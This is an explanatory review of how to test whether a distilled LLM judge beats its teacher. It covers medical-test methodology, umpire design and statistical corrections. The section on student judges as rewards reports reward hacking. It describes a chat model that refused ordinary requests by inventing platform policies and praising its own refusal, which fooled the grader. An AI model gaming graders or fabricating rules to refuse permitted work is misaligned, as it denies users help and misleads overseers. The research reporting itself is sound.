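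The human labels had also shaped the student, although it never trained on them. They guided the teacher's prompts, and the researchers used them to track progress over 15 rounds of training. In each round, the researchers collected thousands of new replies, found the ones on which GPT-4 and the student disagreed, and added them to the training data with GPT-4's verdicts. Agreement with GPT-4 and accuracy on the 600 items rose together.

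*HarmBench* also provides a second classifier for developers to use while they design attacks, so that they don't optimise directly against the official one. The researchers trained it from a different base model on half of the same data. The official classifier made 41 errors, and the second shared 26 of them. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about four. An attack that exploits one classifier's mistakes will therefore often work on the other, although the researchers consider the two "distinct enough" for this purpose.

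### A student that learned from experts too

CheXbert has the strongest lead in the table, and its developers reported the results of each stage separately. The teacher, CheXpert, is a program that uses word lists and grammatical rules to decide whether a report confirms a condition, rules it out or leaves it uncertain. The students are versions of BERT, tested on reports from a different collection than the training reports.

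| Judge | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, the teacher | 0.743 | 0.719–0.764 |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels only | 0.755 | 0.731–0.774 |
| Student trained on radiologists' labels only | 0.705 | 0.680–0.725 |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels, then the radiologists' | 0.775 | 0.753–0.795 |
| CheXbert, which adds medical pretraining and reworded copies of the expert-labelled reports | 0.798 | 0.775–0.816 |
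| A radiologist | 0.805 | 0.784–0.823 |

Training on the teacher's labels alone accounts for 0.012 of the final gain of 0.055. The intervals for teacher and student overlap, but this doesn't show whether their performance differs, because both were scored on the same reports and the reports' difficulty affects both scores. Smit and colleagues calculated a paired interval only for the final model, and it extends about 0.016 on either side of the gain. If the interval for the student trained only on the teacher's labels is about as wide, it includes zero.

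Still, some of that student's corrections are real. CheXpert missed "cariomegaly" because its word list contains only the correct spelling, "cardiomegaly". It also recorded a fracture from the phrase "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" because the wording matched none of its negation rules. The student got both right. CheXpert repeats these errors whenever the same wording appears, but unusual wordings are rare among 190,000 reports, and the student had seen thousands of correct labels on similar sentences. BERT's earlier training on ordinary text would have helped it recognise the similarity. The student also made mistakes that the rules avoid, which is why the net gain is small.

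Most of the improvement came with the radiologists' labels, which covered only 1,000 reports. The final model's lead over the teacher is well outside sampling error. A student that had the medical pretraining and reworded copies of reports, but never saw the teacher's labels, scored 0.770, also above the teacher. Adding the teacher's labels raised the score by nearly 0.03. The teacher was therefore useful to a student that surpassed it, mainly by providing labels to train on before the radiologists' smaller set.

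### Newer answers and new questions

Even a judge's well-tested lead over its teacher was measured on particular questions, with answers from particular models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when either changes. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known results, so the answer key did not depend on a teacher's opinion. For each problem, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

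The researchers split the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a mostly newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three base models as judges, using three methods on each. A teacher model wrote the explanations the judges learned from, and the known results determined which explanations counted as good or bad examples.

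| Change | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A judge trained on older models' answers moves to newer models' answers | −0.9 to −6.2 |
| Training on newer answers instead, when judging newer answers | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Training on newer answers instead, when judging older answers | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| A judge moves from questions in its training set to unseen questions | +0.6 to −10.2 |

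All nine judges did worse on the newer answers. Some of that loss may have little to do with the judges being out of date, because a strong model's wrong answers can be harder to catch. The results for supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to ordinary distillation, suggest this. One judge trained this way lost 4.1 points on newer answers, and training it on newer answers instead recovered only 0.3. But with DPO, which also trains on bad examples, retraining on newer answers more than made up for the loss in all three base models.

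Developers may not have to train a judge from scratch each time they need one for newer answers. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained with DPO on older answers and continued their training on newer ones. Two came within a point of a judge trained only on newer answers, and the third remained 3.3 points behind.

Changing the questions had a larger effect. The researchers tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training set and on answers to unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the largest base model had the biggest drops. A test set that pairs familiar questions with new answers would therefore overstate how well a judge will do in use.

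The study doesn't score the teacher on the same shifts, so we can't subtract these losses directly from a student's lead. A large general model may also judge newer answers less accurately. But TrueTeacher's average lead was 2.9 points and How2Judge's deficit was 2.5. Changes of that size are common in the table, so a student and teacher could easily swap ranks when they judge answers from next year's models.

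### What a model learned to write for a student judge

Evaluation is harder when the model being judged was trained to score well with that judge. This situation is common because developers often use a distilled judge as a reward model, whose scores steer a chat model's training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good agreement with a teacher makes a student judge safe to use this way.

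The teacher was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers treated as the gold standard. It graded answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models learned to predict the grades. Some of these students gave a grade immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by copying the teacher's. The researchers then used each student to train small chat models and had the teacher grade the results.

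The students' agreement with the teacher, given here as Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure that is 1 for perfect agreement), didn't predict what happened.

| Student judge | Agreement with the teacher | Teacher's final grades for the chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, grade only | 0.878 | Low |
| The same, with a rubric from the teacher for each question | 0.897 | Low |
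| 8 billion, reasons first but never saw the teacher's reasoning | 0.860 | Low |
| 4 billion, copies the teacher's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8 billion, copies the teacher's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

With the grade-only students, the chat models learned to exploit the student's mistakes. Most eventually got grades close to the maximum of 9 from the student while the teacher's grades for the same answers fell, a pattern called reward hacking. Larger students delayed it but didn't prevent it, and it happened even with the student that agreed most closely with the teacher.

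The teacher's grades for chat models trained by students that copied its reasoning rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then shot up. But one of these models, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, was refusing requests and inventing policies to justify the refusals. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy prohibited writing text. It then added a line to signal the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

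The teacher gave these answers high grades. The researchers rewrote its instructions several times, including rules aimed at this trick, but the teacher still failed to catch it. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a reference model. In creative writing, the refusing model won 89.6% of its comparisons, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the teacher, so we can't tell from this result whether the trick would work on another company's judge.

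Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the teacher's reasoning makes a student more effective if the goal is high grades from the teacher. Put another way, a student that reproduces the teacher's reasoning also reproduces its blind spots, and a chat model trained with the student as its grader learns to exploit them. When the student had learned to reason without the teacher's example, the tricks that worked on the student didn't work on the teacher. Checking a student's results with its teacher can therefore expose errors that only the student makes but miss those they share.

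How2Judge has also served as a reward, with a better outcome. Training against it raised three models' scores on the *How2Everything* benchmark by 10 to 13 points. Without a length control, models made large apparent gains by writing answers up to 1.5 times the reference length, so the researchers added a reward for keeping to the right length. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both confirmed the improvement, though GPT-5's confirmation is weak evidence because it was the teacher, and Gemini's is stronger. The models' average scores on 12 other benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and programming with checkable answers, also rose slightly, so the models had not learned to refuse everything. But the researchers report no new human labels for the instructions the trained models wrote, so the size of the gain still depends on language models' ratings.

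### Why validation expires

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz makes a general argument about such cases, using search engines and systems that write answers from search results. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on the systems that exist at the time. When the verdicts agree well, developers trust the judge and start to build it into their systems, perhaps to reorder search results or choose training data. The judge then scores systems that are no longer like the ones on which people checked it, and part of a high score comes from the system having had access to the judge's preferences.

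Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral. It doesn't require anyone to cheat, and the systems may improve at first, because people often like what a good judge likes. But the judge's score can keep rising after the benefit to people has stopped increasing, and a leaderboard doesn't show when that happens. Clarke and Dietz's simulation, in which search systems reordered their results with the judge's own labels, shows roughly how far the score and the benefit can diverge. The new paper adds an argument but no experiment, so it doesn't establish how quickly they diverge in practice.

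Le and colleagues used the same student judge to train a much smaller model that helps choose live results in LinkedIn's search engine and to measure whether those results had improved. By the judge's grades, the share of poor matches in the top ten fell by 29% in one experiment and 51% in the next. LinkedIn's daily active users rose by 0.12% and 0.13% in the same experiments. That count doesn't depend on the judge, so the results probably did get better for members. But it can't confirm the 51% drop, some of which may have come from the small model learning to choose results that the judge grades highly.

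Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a judge. It must be independent of the systems it scores. It should answer narrow questions that a person can inspect, rather than give one overall grade. It should work from material that people prepared and that a language model couldn't guess from the query, such as a list of facts a good answer must contain. People must recheck it on current systems in every evaluation cycle. A developer can arrange the last three, but independence also depends on what other developers build.

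On this view, panels of judges, hidden labels and varied prompts offer only temporary protection. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, explains that a system can use whatever an evaluator can use. If a panel of five models grades the leaderboard, a developer can train a system against such a panel. Human judgement is supposed to be the exception because nobody can install it as a reusable component.

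That exception is limited, because developers have trained models on human preferences for years, and a model can learn to please people with confident or flattering answers just as it can learn to please a judge. But developers can't collect fresh human verdicts millions of times during training, or know in advance how new annotators will judge new answers. The labels therefore protect against this as much because they are new as because people wrote them.

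How2Judge's 80.5% agreement with three annotators was measured only on instructions that nobody had yet optimised for How2Judge. A model trained for a thousand steps to satisfy that judge writes a different kind of instruction, and the judge's accuracy on those is unknown until people label some.

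## What evidence would justify saying the student is better?

Medicine has long faced the same problem, because a new test for a disease may be better than the test doctors already trust, called the reference standard. Researchers usually measure a new test's accuracy by how often it matches the reference standard. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* explains that this works well if the new test is only a cheaper or easier version of the old one. If the new test is meant to be much better, an imperfect reference standard limits the accuracy researchers can measure.

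Blood tests for heart attacks, for example, measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. According to *High-Sensitivity Troponin Highlights the Need for New Methods to Evaluate Diagnostic Tests*, the original tests were imprecise at the level doctors used to diagnose a heart attack, and newer tests measure low levels more precisely. Suppose a new test flags a patient whom the old one cleared. If the old test is the answer key, this counts as a false alarm, even if the patient's heart is damaged.

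### The fair umpire

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, suggest concentrating on the patients on whom the two tests disagree and using a "fair umpire" to settle those disagreements. A fair umpire can make mistakes, but it can tell patients with the disease from those without it, and it isn't biased towards either test. It can be another test, but it can also be how patients fare later, how they respond to treatment, or whether they had contact with a cause of the disease.

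In the troponin example, researchers could follow the patients whom only the new test flags and count how many have a heart attack within a year. This check would produce many errors, since some people with damaged hearts won't have a heart attack that year. But those errors don't depend on which test flagged the patient, provided that doctors don't treat anyone differently because of either result.

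A simulation in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* supports this emphasis on fairness. An imperfect reference strongly biased the estimated difference between two tests only when its errors were closely tied to one test's errors and unrelated to the other's. If a teacher writes the answer key, or people write it after reading the teacher's verdicts, the key's errors are tied to the teacher's in the same one-sided way.

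Medicine has no settled procedure for the final step of replacing the reference, though. White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies for their August 2026 review, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, and found only 13 that dealt with the question. They call for formal guidance.

### Why settling only the disagreements can mislead

Checking the cases on which two tests disagree is the most efficient way to find out which test is better, but it's easy to misuse. In discrepant analysis, researchers check only those cases, count every agreed case as correct, and report the result as the new test's accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, advises against this in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which includes a worked example with 220 people whose true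 condition is known.

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Both tests right | 204 |
| Only the new test right | 8 |
| Only the old test right | 1 |
| Both tests wrong | 7 |

The new test is right for 212 of the 220 people, or 96.4%. Researchers using discrepant analysis would retest only the nine people on whom the tests disagree and find that the new test was right about eight of them. They would then count all 211 agreed cases as correct, including the seven that both tests got wrong, and report 219 out of 220, or 99.5%.

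Rechecking only the cases where a new test and the reference disagree can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. This favors the new test even if the method used to settle the disagreements is useless, and the FDA points out that a coin toss would also improve the score. LinkedIn's team similarly reread only the items on which its teacher and its experts differed, so its corrections could only raise the teacher's agreement with the answer key.

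The FDA says that resolving disputes can reveal which test is right more often, but not how much more. Resolving them does give the difference in overall accuracy among these 220 people, which is exactly 7 in 220, or 3.2 points, regardless of how many agreed cases both tests got wrong. But it doesn't show how accurate either test is. The new test makes 8 errors in total and the old test 15, so the new test removes about half of the errors. The disputed cases alone, where the new test makes one error and the old test eight, would suggest that it removes nearly all of them.

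Researchers still use discrepant analysis on AI systems. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* evaluates software that looks for blood clots in lung scans. When the software and the radiologist's report agreed, the researchers treated their shared answer as correct. Doctors reviewed only the disagreements, and they could see the software's output while reviewing them.

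*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is a better model. It reports the results of retesting disputed samples but does not use them to recalculate the test's performance. Measuring absolute accuracy also requires checking a random sample of the cases where the two methods agreed, as the FDA recommends.

### Who could act as umpire for two judges?

Comparing a student with its teacher requires a way to determine which answer is better, or whether an answer is acceptable, without favoring either judge. There are five main candidates.

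| Umpire | Why its errors may be independent | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who don't see the judges' verdicts | The verdicts can't influence them | Tastes they already share with one judge, and errors that experts overlook |
| Tests, calculations or proofs | A program computes the result without either judge | Tone, usefulness and other qualities with no exact answer |
| Planted errors | The developer knows where each error is | Errors nobody thought to plant |
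| Later real-world outcomes | Events don't depend on a judge's opinion | Answers that nobody used, and outcomes with many other causes |
| A model from another family | It lacks some preferences specific to the teacher's family | Errors that most language models share |

Blinding the experts matters because, as Soboroff notes, people tend to trust a computer's suggestion more than they should. The same experts are also hard to recruit again. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on business decisions, warns that another panel would produce different numbers, and that extending the test to newer models becomes infeasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

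Blinding doesn't remove a preference that people share with the teacher. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a method for removing a judge's preference for long answers. The method helped on LLMBar, where the human labels don't favor length. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and the method reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 0.52 to 0.43. The paper attributes this to length being a real sign of quality there. But the results would look the same if the human scorers simply preferred longer summaries, so a student without its teacher's preference for length could score worse than the teacher on such labels.

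Calculations avoid this problem. On the train question, anyone can add 95 minutes to 14:50 and see that the teacher's preference for Answer B is wrong. Software tests work similarly for code, although a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Proof checkers are stricter, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question. A student that beats its teacher on such items has shown that it is better at judging arithmetic or code, but it may be no better at judging letters of complaint.

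Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) observe in *JudgeBench* that most tests of judges focus on human preferences, even as models' answers become more sophisticated and need stronger judges.

A developer can plant an error by changing one detail in a correct answer, then check whether each judge detects it. The developer must also show the judges the unaltered answers, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. Crude errors are too easy to catch. Chaganti's mismatched summaries, for example, couldn't show whether the jury would catch a plausible invention. If a language model plants the errors, it may also produce the kinds of mistake that language models detect.

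Outcomes are the evidence closest to what people care about. For example, a company that sends complaint letters could see which ones get refunds. But if the teacher's verdict decides which of two letters the company sends, nobody learns whether the other would have got the refund. When the teacher and student disagree, the company would have to choose between the two letters at random, and do so in enough cases to average out everything else that affects a refund.

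A model from another family is the easiest third judge to use, but also the hardest to defend. It should be unrelated to both the teacher and the model the student was trained from, which may come from different families. Chaganti excluded both families from the jury, hid which system had written each answer, and trusted a result only if it held for each juror separately. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* used agents and judges from a single family, so its results don't show whether the faults it found are specific to that family or apply to language-model judges generally.

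### A worked design

Suppose a developer runs a student and its teacher on 10,000 new items, each a choice between two answers, and they disagree on 1,000. Counting the disagreements takes no human labour, because it doesn't require knowing which model is right. The developer draws 200 of the 1,000 at random and gives them to experts, who see the task and the two answers but not which answer either model chose. The experts agree with the student on 116 items and with the teacher on 84.

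The student has won 58% of the sampled disputes. If the two judges were equally good, each dispute would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about 3% of such experiments. This calculation is called a sign test. By the disagreement formula, the student's estimated lead in accuracy is

$$0.10 \times (2 \times 0.58 - 1) = 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3 points, so the student is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

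Labelling only the disputes takes far fewer labels than labelling items drawn at random from all 10,000. Because the judges agree on nine in ten items, the experts would have needed about 2,000 random labels to measure the lead this precisely. Even so, 200 disputes are rather few. If the student's true share is 58%, an experiment of this size would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about 60% of the time. With around 300 disputes, that would rise to 80%.

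The developer can estimate both judges' accuracy by having the experts also check 100 of the agreed items. If the shared verdict is right on 88 of them, the student's estimated accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.58$, or 85.0%, and the teacher's is 83.4%. Each figure is uncertain by about six points because the experts checked only 100 agreed items, but this uncertainty is common to both judges and doesn't affect the student's lead. Mixing the agreed items with the disputed ones also keeps the experts from knowing which are disputed.

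All this assumes that the experts are always right. If $w$ is the student's true share of the disputes and the umpire errs with probability $e$ regardless of who is right, the share it reports is on average

$$w(1-e) + (1-w)e.$$

With $w = 0.58$ and $e = 0.1$, this is 56.4%. The table compares this umpire with two that make just as many mistakes but always in favour of the same judge.

| Umpire | Student's reported share | Estimated lead |
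|---|---|---|
| Always right | 58% | +1.6 points |
| Wrong on 10% of disputes, at random | 56.4% | +1.3 points |
| Wrong on 10%, always in the teacher's favour | 48% | −0.4 points |
| Wrong on 10%, always in the student's favour | 68% | +3.6 points |

An umpire's random mistakes shrink the lead without reversing it, and collecting about 310 disputes instead of 200 restores the lost statistical power. More data can't correct an umpire's bias. If the student had really won 45% of the disputes, the umpire in the last row would report 55%, turning a one-point deficit into a one-point lead, and a larger sample would only make that error look more certain.

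The 200 disputes have to be a random sample, because a developer who picks the interesting ones may pick those the student got right. If many disputes come from the same task, they are not independent, and the sign test will overstate the evidence. The experts also need an option for answers that are equally good. The FDA advises against discarding unclear results and suggests, among other options, calculating the scores twice, with the unclear results counted first one way and then the other. If 20 of the 200 disputes were undecided and the student won 104 of the rest, its share would be between 52% and 62%, depending on whether the undecided disputes were counted against it or for it.

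### When people are the weaker reference

Human labels may be less accurate than either judge. Soboroff describes work at a commercial search engine where a language model's labels were more accurate than those of outside labellers, though no better than those of a trained team. The company could tell because it ranked its sources of labels by quality, with crowd workers near the bottom.

Human judgments that are often wrong can still, in principle, show whether the student is better, as long as their errors favour neither the student nor the teacher. Suppose people are right on only 60% of the items where the two disagree. A student that is actually right on 58% of those items would then appear to be right on 51.6%. The student still correctly comes out ahead, but it takes about 5,000 disagreements to provide as much evidence as 200 would if the human judgments were always right.

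Weak umpires are seldom fair, though. On the train question, an umpire in a hurry may prefer Answer B because its working looks careful, which is the same mistake the teacher makes. If such items are common among the disputes, the umpires will side with the teacher over a student that has learned to check the arithmetic, and adding more hurried umpires won't change that.

A better approach is to make the umpire more reliable on the disputed items. The developer can give people more time, a calculator or the source documents, and ask them narrower questions, such as whether the final time is right. This is practical because the judges agree on most items. An expert who spends half an hour on each of 200 disputes needs less time in total than one who spends a minute on each of 10,000 items.

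Experts can also agree on written criteria for a good answer. The FDA accepts reference standards that a panel constructs this way if the panel works independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a sample. For judges, this means fixing the criteria before reading the disputes, because the experts may otherwise adjust them to justify a verdict they have already seen.

Without an impartial standard for comparing the student with its teacher, a developer can still claim that the student is cheaper, more consistent or close to its teacher, but not that it is more accurate.

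### A fair opponent

The student should also be compared with the teacher at its best. Developers should run the current version of the teacher themselves and include a majority vote over several calls as one baseline, since a student that only matches the vote has corrected nothing beyond random error. They should record the version and the dates. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks in the spring of 2026 and describe the results as a snapshot, since the models may have changed afterwards. If the version that wrote the training labels is still available, developers should test it too. A student may beat the old teacher but lose to the new one, and someone choosing a judge today needs the result against the new one.

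The teacher's prompt should get as much tuning as the student did. If a developer used 300 human labels to choose among training runs, the same 300 labels should be available for choosing the teacher's prompt and examples. Changing only the prompt moved GPT-4's score on the PandaLM test by 12 points, far more than the student's lead in the worked design. Once both judges are final, the developer needs new items for the comparison, because when many students are scored on the tuning labels, the top score will be partly due to luck.

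Both judges must grade the same items, and the items should resemble those the judges will grade in use. The FDA warns about studies that leave out the cases between very healthy and very ill, which makes a diagnostic test look better than it is. A test set for judges has the same flaw if it leaves out every item on which the annotators disagreed.

Comparing verdicts item by item also matters, because two judges can rank systems identically while disagreeing about individual answers. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which human and automatic rankings matched perfectly, but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

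### Making a few human labels go further

Developers often have thousands of labels from a model and only a few hundred from people. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two. It takes a score based on the model's labels and corrects it by the average error that people find in a small random sample of them.

To estimate a student's accuracy, let $\tilde z_i$ be 1 if the teacher's label marks the student's verdict on item $i$ as right and 0 if not, and let $z_j$ be the same according to people. With $N$ items that have only the teacher's label and $n$ that have both, the estimate is

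$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (z_j - \tilde z_j).$$

Suppose the student scores 90% against the teacher's labels on the large set. On 500 items that people have also labelled, it scores 89% against the teacher's labels and 84% against the human ones. The teacher's labels overstate the student's accuracy by five points on those items, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 5, or 85%.

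The correction removes the teacher's bias on average, even if that bias is large, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. With the accuracies from the worked design, the standard error (the typical error from sampling) is 1.6 points using the 500 human labels alone and 1.8 points after the correction. The teacher's labels slightly increase the standard error because they provide little information about where this student is wrong.

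Dorner and colleagues describe the remedy, a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human score. The best weight on the corrected estimate depends on how closely the teacher labels track the true ones. Here it is about 0.3, which gives $0.3 \times 85 + 0.7 \times 84$, or 84.3%. The standard error falls to just under 1.6 points. In this example, an unlimited supply of teacher labels improves precision only as much as adding about 34 human labels to the 500 would.

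Results like this are unavoidable when the evaluated model is as good as the model supplying the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. For two-way choices, this is roughly because the teacher's labels can at best flag every error the student makes, and each of the teacher's own errors then flags a verdict the student got right. If the teacher makes at least as many errors as the student, at least half of the flags are false alarms.

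This limit applies to any student that has truly overtaken its teacher, and the teacher's labels help less to prove it as the student improves. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A stronger model from another family, if one exists, could reduce the number more than the teacher does. For comparing two judges, labelling their disagreements reduces it far more than using either model, and did so by about nine tenths in the worked design.

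Another correction uses the error rates of the model acting as umpire. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start with how often it accepts correct answers, $q_1$, and how often it rejects incorrect ones, $q_0$. If it accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

An umpire that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones would give a raw score of 84% to a model that is right 90% of the time. The formula recovers the true accuracy, since (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.9. Researchers need human labels on some answers to estimate the umpire's two rates, and in one of the paper's examples about 200 labelled answers were enough for a confidence interval less than ten points wide. The method still works if the new items are easier or harder overall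 than the human-labelled ones, but only if the umpire's two error rates stay the same.

That condition can fail badly when researchers compare two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 points |
| Mistral's raw grades | −12.7 points |
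| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points |

Mistral was much worse at spotting errors and accepting correct answers from Gemma than from Qwen. Using one set of error rates for both therefore made a wrong result more extreme, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The last method got the direction right but tripled the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the umpire's error rates separately for each system and making a weaker claim when those rates are poor or differ a lot. Comparing a student with its teacher requires the same precautions, because an umpire may catch one judge's mistakes more easily than the other's.

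Developers may also ask whether a model can replace human annotators altogether. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test of this that needs only a modest number of human-labelled examples. In trials with six language models on ten datasets, some models could replace people on some tasks. The test assumes that the same people label every item, a requirement that *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's label, and checks whether the labels in the mixed panel agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in roughly half of the cases tested.

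Passing the test would justify using a model from another family as one of several umpires, especially if the test items were disputes between the student and the teacher, which are likely to be harder than average. It wouldn't show that a student is better than its teacher, because both could pass. The test also favors models that share the human annotators' preferences, including mistaken ones. If the annotators all prefer an answer that shows its working to one that gives the correct arrival time, a model that checks the arithmetic will lower the panel's agreement and may fail.

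### What a paper should report

Fiedler and the FDA both provide reporting guidance, for judge evaluations and medical tests respectively. Adapted to a student and its teacher, it suggests that a paper claiming a win should report:

- whether the student is more accurate, more consistent or closer to a set of recorded labels;
- who or what produced the training and test labels, and whether anyone saw a model's verdict first;
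- the teacher's version, prompt, dates and number of votes, and how much human-labelled data went into tuning each judge;
- how often the judges agree, and how many of the checked disputes went to the student, to the teacher and to neither;
- how often the shared verdict was right in a random sample of agreed items;
- who settled the disputes, what they could see, and how often they err in each judge's favour;
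- the lead with a confidence interval, along with any correction and the labels behind it;
- where the items came from, which models wrote the answers, and how the lead varies between kinds of item.
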